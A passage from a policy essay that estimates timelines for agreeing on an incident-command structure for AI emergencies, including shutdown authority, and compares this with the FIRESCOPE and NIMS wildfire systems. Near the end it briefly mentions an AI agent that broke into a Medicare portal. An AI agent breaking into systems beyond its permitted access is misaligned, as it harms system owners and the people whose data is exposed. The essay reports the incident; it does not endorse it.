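| A few developers and friendly governments agree on terms, levels and contacts | 1–2 years | They can borrow existing material, as the authors of NIMS did |
| Most leading developers and several governments formally adopt them | 3–5 years | Faster than FIRESCOPE, but with more lawyers |
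| Staff use them from habit | 5–10 years | Neither FIRESCOPE nor NIMS managed this sooner |
| One country gives an official the power to order a shutdown | 1–3 years | California went from the Oakland Hills fire to working regulations in three |
| Rival powers agree on a common authority | Unknown | Neither history offers a precedent |

The estimates are judgements based on two American cases, so the ranges could easily be wrong. They also assume that somebody starts the talks, but no government has yet invited the developers to draft a common structure.

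A common structure for AI emergencies could be built faster than the Incident Command System was, for several reasons. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and some of them already use the title of incident commander. They would have no radios to replace. Governments can also move quickly after a scare, and Australia took 47 days to go from the review's terms of reference to its recommendations. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. The 1970 fires made progress politically possible in California, although agreement still came slowly.

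Competition could also slow the work. The FIRESCOPE agencies already lent each other engines and wanted much the same result, while AI companies compete with each other, as do the governments that would have to sign an agreement. The vocabulary may also need to change as AI does, whereas grass fires behave much as they did in 1972. Negotiators who had spent the past four years agreeing on terms for AI emergencies would have started within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and might well have left out the kind of agent that broke into the Medicare portal. A short list of terms that members revise every year would probably be more useful than a complete one that takes until 2030.
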